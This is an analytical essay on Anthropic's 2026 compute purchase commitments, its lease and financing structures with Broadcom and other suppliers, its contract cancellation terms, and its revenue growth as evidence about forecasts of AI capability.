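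The price of the enlarged SpaceX deal is probably a poor guide to its size. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, up from the $1.25 billion a month that InterCapital reports for the original contract. The new rate is $37 billion a year, which would buy 2.5 to 3.7 GW at Amodei's price. But Google's and Amazon's deliveries already account for about 2 GW of the 3.5 GW, before counting any of the older chips. Either the fleet is much bigger than the two people said or, more likely, Anthropic is paying SpaceX well above Amodei's price to get chips quickly.

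If the fleet doubles in 2027, it will end the year at about 7 GW. If all of the growth came from the deals in the table, 5.8 GW of the 12.3 GW would have arrived by then, and the other 6.5 GW would come in 2028 or later, or not at all. The contract values also suggest a late schedule, though less strongly. About a quarter of the $542 billion to $567 billion that Forlini found in the October filing is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. As of 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to the newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

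This schedule fits Amodei's February 2026 hunch of one to three years better than it fits the web page. If powerful AI arrived in 2027 and customers took a year or two to start paying for it at scale, Anthropic would need most of its capacity in 2028 and 2029. But Anthropic would order on much the same schedule if it only expected Claude to keep selling well.

The early end of the forecast has a harder problem. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that training one leading model would take about 5 GW by 2027. At the end of 2026 the company would have around 3.5 GW for all uses, including serving customers. Even at the end of 2027, a 5 GW training run would take about 70% of its compute, which is divided among four kinds of chip at many sites. So either the best model of early 2027 needs far less power than Anthropic projected, or Anthropic won't be able to train it by then.

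Anthropic might have wanted more compute in 2027 than it could get. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, said in September 2026 that finding enough was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". The company began considering sites of 200 megawatts, smaller than it originally wanted, and later sites as small as 50. Ordinary problems also slow construction. In upstate New York, TeraWulf had to compete for electricians with the owners of the Buffalo Bills, who were building a football stadium, and it asked the local union for the names of travelling electricians even though they would cost more. Delays from problems like this could easily push a few hundred megawatts from one year into the next.

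But scarcity is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's extra 3.5 GW would be about a tenth of what Amodei guessed the industry would build in 2027. Anthropic might have had a larger share if it had ordered earlier or been willing to risk more money.

### What the April orders suggest

Chips that arrive in January 2027 after a wait of 12 to 18 months were ordered between July 2025 and January 2026. If Anthropic was preparing for powerful AI in early 2027, the relevant orders are therefore Google's first gigawatt, the Fluidstack sites and the Microsoft agreement, all from autumn 2025. The Google order was large for its time, and Google Cloud (2025) called it Anthropic's biggest expansion of TPU use so far. Yet by the end of the year Anthropic was running short of compute just to serve its existing customers.

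The big jump came later. Anthropic had put figures on about 2 GW in the autumn, and in two weeks in April 2026 it announced about 10 GW. With the usual wait, an order from that month would bring chips between April and October 2027, too late for the window on the web page. (The gigawatt that Amazon promised for 2026 is an exception, and the two companies had probably planned much of it before the announcement.)

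Anthropic attributed both April deals to customer demand. Anthropic (2026) said the Google and Broadcom capacity would help it serve "extraordinary demand from customers worldwide". Two weeks later, when it announced the Amazon deal, it admitted that rapid growth had hurt reliability at peak hours, especially for consumers, and promised "meaningful compute in the next three months". In both announcements, it also said its run-rate revenue had tripled since the end of 2025.

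None of the six announcements, from Google's in October 2025 to SpaceX's in May 2026, mentions "powerful AI" or gives a date for it. The Fluidstack announcement comes closest. In it, Anthropic (2025) quoted Amodei as saying, "We're getting closer to AI that can accelerate scientific discovery", and he added that reaching it would take infrastructure. The Microsoft and Nvidia announcement six days later was mostly about which Microsoft products would offer Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

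The omission is weak evidence that the forecast played no part. Anthropic wrote these announcements with its suppliers for customers and investors, and some of those customers were hitting usage limits. A prediction about Nobel-level machines would have been out of place, even if everyone who negotiated the deal believed it.

Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's forecast did not become more urgent. If anything, it slipped, since the one to three years Amodei gave in February 2026 extends well past early 2027. Over the same period, revenue more than tripled and compute orders grew about fivefold. That growth in orders would be odd if Anthropic bought compute mainly because of its forecast.

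One complication is that The Indian Express traces the buying spree to the shortage of late 2025, before most of that growth, and UA.News mentions a March 2026 agreement on how Broadcom would help finance the leases. So Anthropic must have been negotiating when it could see that it was short of compute, but before it knew that revenue would pass $30 billion.

Revenue also determines what a company can afford. Amodei's rule was to order an amount of compute that Anthropic could survive in a bad year, and a bad year looks much better after revenue triples. Suppliers and lenders will also sign bigger contracts with a company that sells more. Anthropic may have wanted 10 GW in the autumn and been unable to pay for it until the spring. In that case, the forecast could explain what it wanted and the revenue could explain the date, and the orders would look the same.

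The April orders would make sense without powerful AI, though. Running all 12.3 GW would cost about $123 billion to $185 billion a year at Amodei's price. Anthropic's revenue was $30 billion in April 2026, and it would cover that cost by the spring of 2031 if it grew by 33% to 44% a year. This is again arithmetic, and it ignores salaries and the deals with no published size. That growth would be fast for a company of Anthropic's size but much slower than its recent growth, and its managers could have expected it from a somewhat better Claude and more large firms learning to use it.

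## What Anthropic owes, and who bears the loss if demand falls short

If Anthropic's sales grow too slowly to pay for the chips it has ordered, who takes the loss depends on the contract. Anthropic must pay some suppliers in full even if it doesn't use the capacity. It can leave one very large contract on three months' notice. Under another, Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

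### The total and its schedule

Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion in the 10 November amendment to its S-1, up from $895.4 billion in the 2 November amendment. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and substantially all of the remaining $449 billion between 2031 and 2045. It warns on the cover of its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

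Anthropic's payments rise from $70.7 billion in the first year to an average of $117 billion a year over the following 39 months, which end in December 2030 and total about $381 billion. From 2031 the average drops to $30 billion a year, although most of that money is probably due early in the period, since the largest supplier contracts end by 2036. Signed contracts cover less of the later years because the company hasn't finished buying for them, so the drop doesn't mean that Anthropic plans to shrink.

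The total is broader than debt. It covers purchases, leases and short-term commitments, including leases that have not started, according to IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Won't Touch Anthropic's $1.4 Trillion IPO* (2026). It also includes contracts that Anthropic signed after 30 September. The company's actual debt on that date was $6.2 billion, all of it convertible notes held by Amazon, as CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports. (A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares.)

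About a quarter of the total is less certain than the rest. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) found that $213.8 billion of the 2 November figure belonged to agreements that one side could already end, or that would start only if certain conditions were met. A supplier might first have to find financing, secure a site or get a regulator's approval. These agreements account for only $4.2 billion of the $70.7 billion due in the first year, so nearly all of the less certain spending falls after September 2027.

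Anthropic also left some deals out of the total because they have no fixed price. It estimated that these could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, depending on how much capacity the suppliers deliver, when, and on what terms. If all of them went ahead, the total would be between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion. If none did and all the conditional agreements fell through, it would be about $690 billion.

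### Why the published totals disagree

Between September and November 2026, news outlets published totals of $417 billion, $518 billion, $807 billion and $895.4 billion for Anthropic's contractual obligations. At first they had to add up the contracts themselves, because Anthropic had left the table of obligations in its filing empty. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), the table was empty in the first confidential draft in June, in five confidential amendments and in the public filing of 26 October.

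Reuters reported the $518 billion on 29 September from a confidential draft, in a story CNA published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The figure is the sum of six contracts: $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI unit xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for AMD. Reuters said that about 80% of the money was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts make up about 80% of the total, so Reuters was almost certainly referring to those four.

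The $807 billion is MarketWatch's estimate from 26 October, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Tom's Hardware separately added up the contracts in the public filing and got $782 billion to $807 billion. By then the SpaceX contract had grown by $36 billion, and the Google and Microsoft minimums by a combined $17 billion. The total also included a combined $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, and $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips due between 2028 and 2031. Adding these amounts to $518 billion gives exactly the same range.

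The $417 billion figure comes from Fortune, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). It covers agreements that begin in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years. Adding the same $125–150 billion of later chips gives the $542–567 billion in other reports. UA.News dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but that is almost certainly wrong, because Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments on that date at about $55 billion. The figure probably covers agreements that Anthropic signed after the 2025 accounts closed.

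When Anthropic finally filled in the obligations table in its accounts, the total was much smaller, at $320.0 billion, of which $313.8 billion were purchase commitments. The $895.4 billion figure is larger because it also counts leases that have not started and contracts signed after the quarter ended. Minimum purchase commitments grew nearly sixfold in nine months, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June and $313.8 billion in September.

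Anthropic's own total is higher than MarketWatch's even though it leaves out the deals without a fixed price. Fixed-price deals with the suppliers named in the filing account for about $646 billion on the November figures. That leaves at least $255 billion, more than a quarter of the total, for contracts that outsiders know little about. Some of it is probably long leases on buildings and power. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, lists a twenty-year TeraWulf lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky and a CoreWeave deal reported at $6.8 billion. The Financial Times reported a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, though Observer says Reuters could not verify it. None of the named fixed-price contracts runs past 2036, so the payments through 2045 must come from leases like TeraWulf's.

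### What Anthropic can cancel

The table's terms are those Tom's Hardware took from the October filing, and the later figures for Google, Microsoft and Lambda come from TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. In an uncured material breach, the supplier seriously fails to meet its contract obligations and does not fix the failure.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic cancel? |
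|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five years per lease; some running in 2026, more from 2027 | No; the leases end early only on a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only on Google's uncured material breach |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only on Amazon's uncured material breach |
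| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion, up to $49.2 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only on Microsoft's uncured material breach, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only for missed delivery or availability targets, or uncured material breach |
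| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Yes for $34.9 billion; the rest only for uncured material breach or missed delivery milestones |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion, with no fixed sum | First capacity in 2027 | Only on AMD's uncured material breach |

The commitments in the first four rows total about $440 billion, and Anthropic has almost no way to get out of them. The cloud contracts set minimum spending. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in the draft that Reuters saw, and similar terms apply to Amazon. Anthropic's shareholders would bear the cost of any capacity the company didn't need.

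Nscale bills Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. If Nscale builds late, Anthropic gets its chips late but doesn't pay for them in the meantime. These terms don't protect Anthropic if its own customers leave.

SpaceX is the big exception, because Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice after each initial period ends. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, those 90 days cost about $9 billion. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as each initial period ended, it would be out by the end of June 2027. It would have paid at most $22 billion from December 2026 onwards and would avoid most of the $120.5 billion. Anthropic probably pays SpaceX well above the usual price, and some of that premium may be for the right to leave.

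SpaceX can also cancel on 90 days' notice. Its AI unit competes with Anthropic, and if Musk wanted the chips back for that unit, Anthropic would have three months to find replacements. The short notice period limits Anthropic's losses if demand is weak, but if demand is strong, this is the capacity it could lose most quickly.

It's unclear whether the $900.9 billion includes the SpaceX months that either side could cancel. July to September 2027 alone would cost about $9 billion, but Anthropic listed only $4.2 billion as conditional for the whole first year, so it either left those months out of the total or counted them as firm. If it counted them as firm, it can get out of more than a quarter of the total.

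Lambda missed a deadline to secure the lease on a facility, so either company can now end $34.9 billion of their $41.3 billion agreement. Neither has given notice, and Anthropic wrote that it does not currently intend to terminate. Anthropic might end the agreement if it lost confidence in demand, but would keep waiting if it badly needed chips, so what it does about Lambda in 2027 may be better evidence of its expectations than its decision to sign the contract.

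Anthropic's compute bills are fixed, but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* calls this a "race between pay-per-token revenue growth and a contractually fixed compute bill". Tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies charge, so a customer who uses Claude less pays less that month.

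### How the Broadcom leases work

Broadcom is the largest line in the table, and someone other than Anthropic has accepted much of the risk on it. Rent on the newer part of the leases, which Anthropic calls the 2026 Lease Arrangement, is $125.2 billion. That leaves $36 billion for the older part.

The older lease seems to match a deal that Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described in June 2026. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chips would go to data centres reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. capefearadvisors later reported that such a company had about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom had guaranteed $29 billion.

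The newer arrangement, a $63 billion financing announced on 26 October, works similarly. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) gives its terms.

1. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone finance a newly created company.
2. The company uses the money to buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, so Broadcom gets paid for the hardware at the start.
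3. The company leases the equipment to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic pays rent every quarter, generally starting when the equipment is ready for use, and the company can use the rent to repay its lenders.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the price the equipment sells for.

If Anthropic defaulted, the lenders would bear any shortfall up to 27.5% of the outstanding amount, and Broadcom would bear the rest. Suppose $40 billion were outstanding. Broadcom's promise covers up to 72.5% of that, or $29 billion, less what the used equipment sells for. If the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would be $11 billion short. If it sold for $35 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the lenders would be $5 billion short. Once the equipment is running, Broadcom's maximum liability is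 about $43 billion, which it would owe if the chips were worthless with about $59 billion outstanding.

The chips might sell badly. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them. Anthropic would also be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak, so the equipment would go on sale when few companies wanted more of it. Broadcom would probably be losing other chip orders at the same time.

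Anthropic can also borrow part of the rent from Broadcom. A March 2026 agreement lets it issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes, about a third of the $125.2 billion. It can spend the money only on the quarterly rent for the 2026 lease. By 30 September it had issued none, and the period for drawing the money had not begun.

The notes carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the principal, so Anthropic pays no cash interest before repayment. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate rises to 13%. Assuming yearly compounding, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.30 billion after three years at 9% and $1.44 billion at 13%. The yield on Anthropic's junior debt is about 8.5%, according to thezvi, so 9% is close to a market rate and 13% is a penalty.

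Holders can convert the notes into non-voting shares at 90% of the recent average price, or at 85% if Anthropic has missed the revenue conditions. $1 billion of notes therefore converts into shares worth $1.11 billion at the 10% discount, or $1.18 billion at the 15% discount. Existing shareholders bear the loss from the discount because they end up owning a smaller part of the company.

Anthropic can postpone some of its rent if sales disappoint, but the resulting dilution would be much worse in a bad year. At the listing-day value of $1.8 trillion, converting the full $42 billion of notes at the 90% price would add about 2.6% to the number of shares. If the company were worth a tenth as much and had missed the revenue conditions, the same notes would add 27%, before counting any interest.

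Broadcom sells the chips, may lend Anthropic money to rent them, and covers part of the loss if Anthropic can't pay. Veni Dhir of ADP Ventures told Observer, in *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), that the "biggest guaranteed winners are the infrastructure layer". That description fits Google and Amazon, which can demand their minimum payments, better than it fits Broadcom, whose profit on the chips depends on Anthropic staying in business for five more years. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson, an investment bank, thinks Broadcom has to offer such terms to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some large buyers.

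### Suppliers that are also investors

Several suppliers own part of Anthropic and also sell its models. Amazon bought $8 billion of convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with it. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion as part of the $30 billion Azure deal, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the companies would increasingly be each other's customers. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and supply it with more than $20 billion of computing capacity.

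The listing added to these ties. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* reports that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale at the IPO price. Nearly all of them make or sell something that goes into Anthropic's data centres.

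Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude through their clouds and keep a share of the revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each sales dollar after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing.

Critics call deals like these circular. If a cloud company invests $5 billion in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory spends the money on that company's cloud, the cloud company reports $5 billion more revenue and owns a stake that may rise in value, yet no outside customer has paid either company. Some of Anthropic's funding is tied more tightly to purchases. According to UA.News, part of the funding from Google and AMD depends on Anthropic's lease obligations or on the two companies' equipment coming into service, so Anthropic gets that money only if it goes ahead with the hardware.

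Some of Anthropic's suppliers also fund it, and a sceptic could argue that this weakens the contracts as evidence in two ways. First, Anthropic risks less than the headline totals suggest, because its suppliers provide some of the money it will pay them. Second, a supplier with a large stake may not insist on its minimum payment. If demand collapsed, Amazon might accept a smaller payment rather than push a company it partly owns into bankruptcy. A buyer that expects this can sign for more than it believes it will need.

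Supplier money is too small to explain the totals, though. Anthropic could draw up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, according to UA.News. Adding Amazon's earlier $8 billion, the Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD investments at their maximums and the $26 billion private sale gives $131 billion, or less if some of these overlap. That is under 15% of the $900.9 billion, but it would cover almost two years of payments at the first year's rate. Supplier money therefore matters much more for the bills of 2027 than for those of the 2030s.

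Anthropic also gives up shares or takes on debt to get money from its suppliers, and could have used some of that money for other things, like salaries. It still legally owes its minimums, whoever invested. It can't count on Google or Amazon to forgive them, because their shareholders would ask why they had forgiven billions of dollars owed by a competitor. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that the incentives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own. It also said that raising money through the IPO could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and its funders, which suggests that supplier money came with limits.

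Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, criticises Anthropic from the opposite side. He wrote on 4 November that the company was "betting its entire existence" on optimism, and warned that it might have to pay for compute it did not need. His objection holds only if the contracts are binding, because Anthropic has much less at stake if suppliers would quietly let it out of them.

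Burry's view fits the contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft better. Their minimums total about $279 billion, which Anthropic would owe even if Claude stopped selling, at least until it ran out of cash, so these contracts are the best evidence of what it expects. The Broadcom leases are weaker evidence per dollar, because lenders and Broadcom share the loss in a default. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system.

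The suppliers' willingness to invest is even weaker evidence. Broadcom's guarantee shows that it expects Anthropic to pay its rent, since it could lose tens of billions of dollars if Anthropic doesn't. But Broadcom also earns money on every chip it sells, and might accept that risk to win the order over Nvidia.

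## How fast revenue has grown, and what that says about capability

Anthropic's signed contracts commit it to paying $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027. In the twelve months before that, it sold about $35 billion of AI. It has a lot of cash, but it can't pay that much for long unless its sales keep growing very fast.

### Two ways of counting the same sales

The table compares recognised revenue with run-rate revenue. The recognised figures come from Anthropic's filings, with the yearly ones as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The first run rate, for January 2024, comes from InterCapital. The multiples are calculated from the figures in the table.

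| Year | Recognised revenue | Multiple of the year before | Run rate at year end | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | — | About $87 million | — |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 | About $1 billion | 11 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9 | About $9 billion | 9 |
| 2026 so far | $33.24 billion (nine months) | 7.2 | About $81 billion (31 October) | 9 |

When Amodei told Patel that revenue had grown tenfold a year, he was comparing run rates. Recognised revenue grew even faster in 2025, so run rates didn't overstate the growth, but they do lead to a much higher projection. Amodei extrapolated to $1 trillion from a run rate of $10 billion, while the same tenfold annual growth from the $4.59 billion that Anthropic booked gives $459 billion for 2027.

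The gap between run rate and booked revenue is about what tenfold growth would produce. If a company's run rate climbs from $1 billion to $10 billion over a year at a constant percentage rate, it books (10 − 1)/ln 10 billion dollars, or about $3.9 billion. Anthropic booked more than that in 2025 because it grew faster early in the year. Its run rate had reached $5 billion by August, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*.

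Anthropic's revenue run rate was $14 billion in February 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks these announcements on his blog, lists it as over $30 billion on 6 April and over $47 billion in May. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reported that it was above $65 billion by mid-August, based on documents that Bloomberg had seen. Anthropic left the October figure blank in its S-1 until the 10 November amendment, which put it at about $81 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, calculated that it had been about $71 billion a month earlier.

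Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. If October's $10 billion jump in the run rate came entirely from usage, customers spent only about $770 million more than in September's 28-day window. Anthropic cautions in the filing that nobody has independently verified the run rate, that it isn't a forecast and that holidays can move it.

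Still, the accounts support the run rate. Second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, or $46 billion annualised, and the quarter's midpoint was mid-May, when Anthropic said its run rate had passed $47 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion annualised, which is between the run rates for mid-August and the end of September. So the run rate isn't inflated much, if at all, and mostly runs about half a quarter ahead of the accounts.

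Both series include some low-quality revenue, though. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. On nine months of sales, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. A Barron's article, which Mint carried as *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, suggests that these customers probably include other AI laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers.

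### Does the tenfold pattern hold in 2026?

Anthropic's recognised revenue for the year will almost certainly be at least ten times its 2025 total. Ten times that total is $45.9 billion, so Anthropic needs $12.7 billion in the fourth quarter, about 25% less than it booked in the third. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be $50.2 billion, or 10.9 times the 2025 total.

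The run rate is closer to tenfold growth, which would take it to $90 billion by 31 December. In October it was $9 billion short. thezvi quotes Charles, who bet against tenfold growth in 2026. He had written the bet off, but after seeing the third quarter he gave himself "maybe a 30% chance" of winning. The October figure came out later and must have lowered his odds, since one more month like October would take the run rate past $90 billion. His best hope is probably a Christmas slowdown, because the last 28-day window of the year includes the holiday.

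Growth is so fast, however, that an annual multiple can hide large changes within the year. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* reports quarter-on-quarter growth of 132%, 144% and 47% for the first three quarters of 2026. The next table extends this back to 2025, with each quarter worked out from Anthropic's half-year, third-quarter and full-year totals for 2025 and the year-on-year growth rate in Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). The last column raises each quarter's growth multiple to the fourth power to show how much revenue would multiply in a year at that rate.

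| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Same growth for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.37 billion | — | — |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 111% | 20x |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | 9.5x |
| Q4 2025 | $2.05 billion | 48% | 4.8x |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | 29x |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | 36x |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | 4.6x |

Revenue has to grow 78% a quarter to grow tenfold in a year. Only one quarter in the table is close to that rate, and the rest are far above or below it, so "10x a year" is an average of fast and slow quarters. Revenue grew about as slowly in the third quarter of 2026 as in the last quarter of 2025, which came just before the fastest half-year in the company's history. That is a reason not to read too much into one slow quarter. But the sums are much larger now, and the slowdown shows in dollars as well as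 percentages. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third.

Revenue growth will probably be lower in the fourth quarter, even if business is improving, because Anthropic entered the quarter at a run rate only slightly above its third-quarter average. If the run rate keeps rising at October's pace of 14% a month through December, it would average about $87 billion over the quarter. That means roughly $22 billion of revenue, up only 28% from the third quarter. To match the third quarter's 47% growth, the run rate would have to average almost $100 billion.

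Anthropic doesn't seem to have expected tenfold growth in 2026 either. According to a Reuters report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion*, its base case for 2026, as of October 2025, was $20 billion of annualised revenue and its goal was $26 billion, about two and three times the $9 billion it reached at the end of 2025. It passed the goal by early April, and by October it was at four times the base case. These targets fit Amodei's account, in which tenfold growth was the top of the plan. But Anthropic underestimated its sales by a factor of four within a year, so it can't know much about its sales in 2028, however much it knows about its models.

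### Where the growth came from

Anthropic charges mostly by use, so its revenue can grow without new customers. It reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, according to Financial Express. This means that customers from a year earlier, including those who had since cut back or left, were spending about nine times as much in total. Third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. If the two figures cover comparable periods, customers from a year earlier account for roughly three quarters of current sales.

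The number of customers who spent at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from over 950 to over 11,900. Some of the increase came from existing customers whose spending crossed that threshold. A customer who spent $12,000 the year before and increased their spending at the average rate would now spend $108,000. More than 1,900 customers spent at least $1 million, and about 250 spent at least $10 million. In the first half of 2026, customers above $100,000 brought in $12 billion, or 74% of revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*.

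Five customers, whom Anthropic did not name, accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Together they paid $8.3 billion. If an average customer among the five had left before the third quarter, Anthropic would have lost about $850 million in revenue, or almost a sixth of the quarter's growth.

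Ehsan thinks the wider customer base suggests that revenue can hold up. It may, but the same firms' spending has risen ninefold, so most of them have little experience of paying this much. A finance director who approved $100,000 for a trial will examine a $900,000 expense much more closely.

### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

One explanation for the slowdown is that rivals caught up. thezvi writes that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and that Anthropic's Fable model had problems with its data-retention terms. Astra can account for only a little of the slowdown, because OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, four weeks before the quarter ended. The complaints about Claude cover more of the quarter. If this explanation is right, the slowdown is weak evidence about how quickly AI is improving, because customers took some of their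 work to a competitor and AI as a whole may have sold as well as ever.

Seasonality would be the most harmless cause, since people use work tools less on holiday. thezvi mentions seasonality as a claim others make. The 2025 figures don't support it much, as revenue grew 76% that summer and 48% in the autumn quarter. But one year is a poor test, especially since a new product could have hidden a seasonal dip.

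Lower prices are another possibility. If Anthropic cuts the price of a token, or customers move to a smaller, cheaper model that has become good enough, Anthropic earns less per task. Revenue would then understate the growth in work that Claude does. Anyone using revenue to track capability would count the lower price as a decline, even though a model that does last year's work at a third of the price has improved.

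Anthropic emphasizes scarce compute as the reason growth slowed in the third quarter. It paid a premium for $5 billion of short-term capacity that quarter, which is decent evidence of demand, since a company with too few customers would be unlikely to do that. But scarcity doesn't explain the timing, because Anthropic was also short of compute in the second quarter, when revenue grew 144%. For scarcity to be the main cause, the shortage must have become much worse over the summer, just as the SpaceX chips were arriving. If it is the cause, revenue should jump when the rest of the SpaceX capacity comes online in December.

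The last explanation is the worst for Anthropic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. More than half of the Fortune 500 already spend over $100,000 a year with the company, so there aren't many large American companies left to sign up. Saturation would also be stronger evidence against the forecast than the other explanations. A system close to powerful AI ought to become useful for new kinds of work as it improves, so if demand levelled off once programmers had adopted Claude, that would suggest it was still mainly a programming tool.

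Two facts weigh against saturation. First, over half of Anthropic's customers above $100,000 used both its developer platform and one of its applications in the third quarter, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. Second, the run rate rose 14% in October, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September. thezvi expected a strong fourth quarter for that reason. A rebound soon after the release of a better model fits the first explanation best, although the end of the holidays would produce a similar rebound.

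The recovery was only partial. The run rate rose from $47 billion in May to $81 billion at the end of October, a pace of about threefold growth a year. In October alone, the annualized pace was closer to fivefold. Anthropic warns in the S-1 that it expects run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply.

### Revenue as a way of forecasting capability

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, uses revenue as one anchor for its forecasts, meaning a measurable quantity that can be projected in place of something harder to measure. The group links each tenfold rise in revenue to about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results on many tests into one score. This lets a forecaster convert a projection of revenue into a projection of capability. Revenue growth by a factor of g corresponds to about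 15 × log₁₀(g) points, so threefold growth corresponds to about 7 points.

Revenue has an advantage over test scores as evidence of capability. A developer can raise a model's score by training it for the test, without making it more useful, but customers who pay by use will stop using a model when it is no longer worth the price.

The link works badly over short periods and for a single company. Applied to Anthropic alone, it implies almost 6 points of progress in the second quarter of 2026 and 2.5 in the third. Claude probably didn't improve more than twice as fast in the spring as in the summer, so some of the difference must come from chips, prices and rivals. Those factors should matter less across the whole industry over several years.

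The group also assumes that revenue growth will slow, which seems almost unavoidable. Anthropic values the world's knowledge work at $40 trillion a year. If its run rate kept growing tenfold a year from October's $81 billion, it would pass that figure in mid-2029. One company can't collect all the money paid for knowledge work, even in a world with many genius-level AIs.

If revenue growth falls from tenfold to threefold a year, what that means for capability depends on why it fell. If the exchange rate between capability and revenue hasn't changed, capability is advancing at about half its earlier speed, and any given level will take about twice as long to reach. But if growth slowed because the easy customers have all signed up, capability may be improving as fast as before, and a 15-point gain may now only triple revenue. A forecaster has to decide which is happening, but can't tell from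 the revenue figures.

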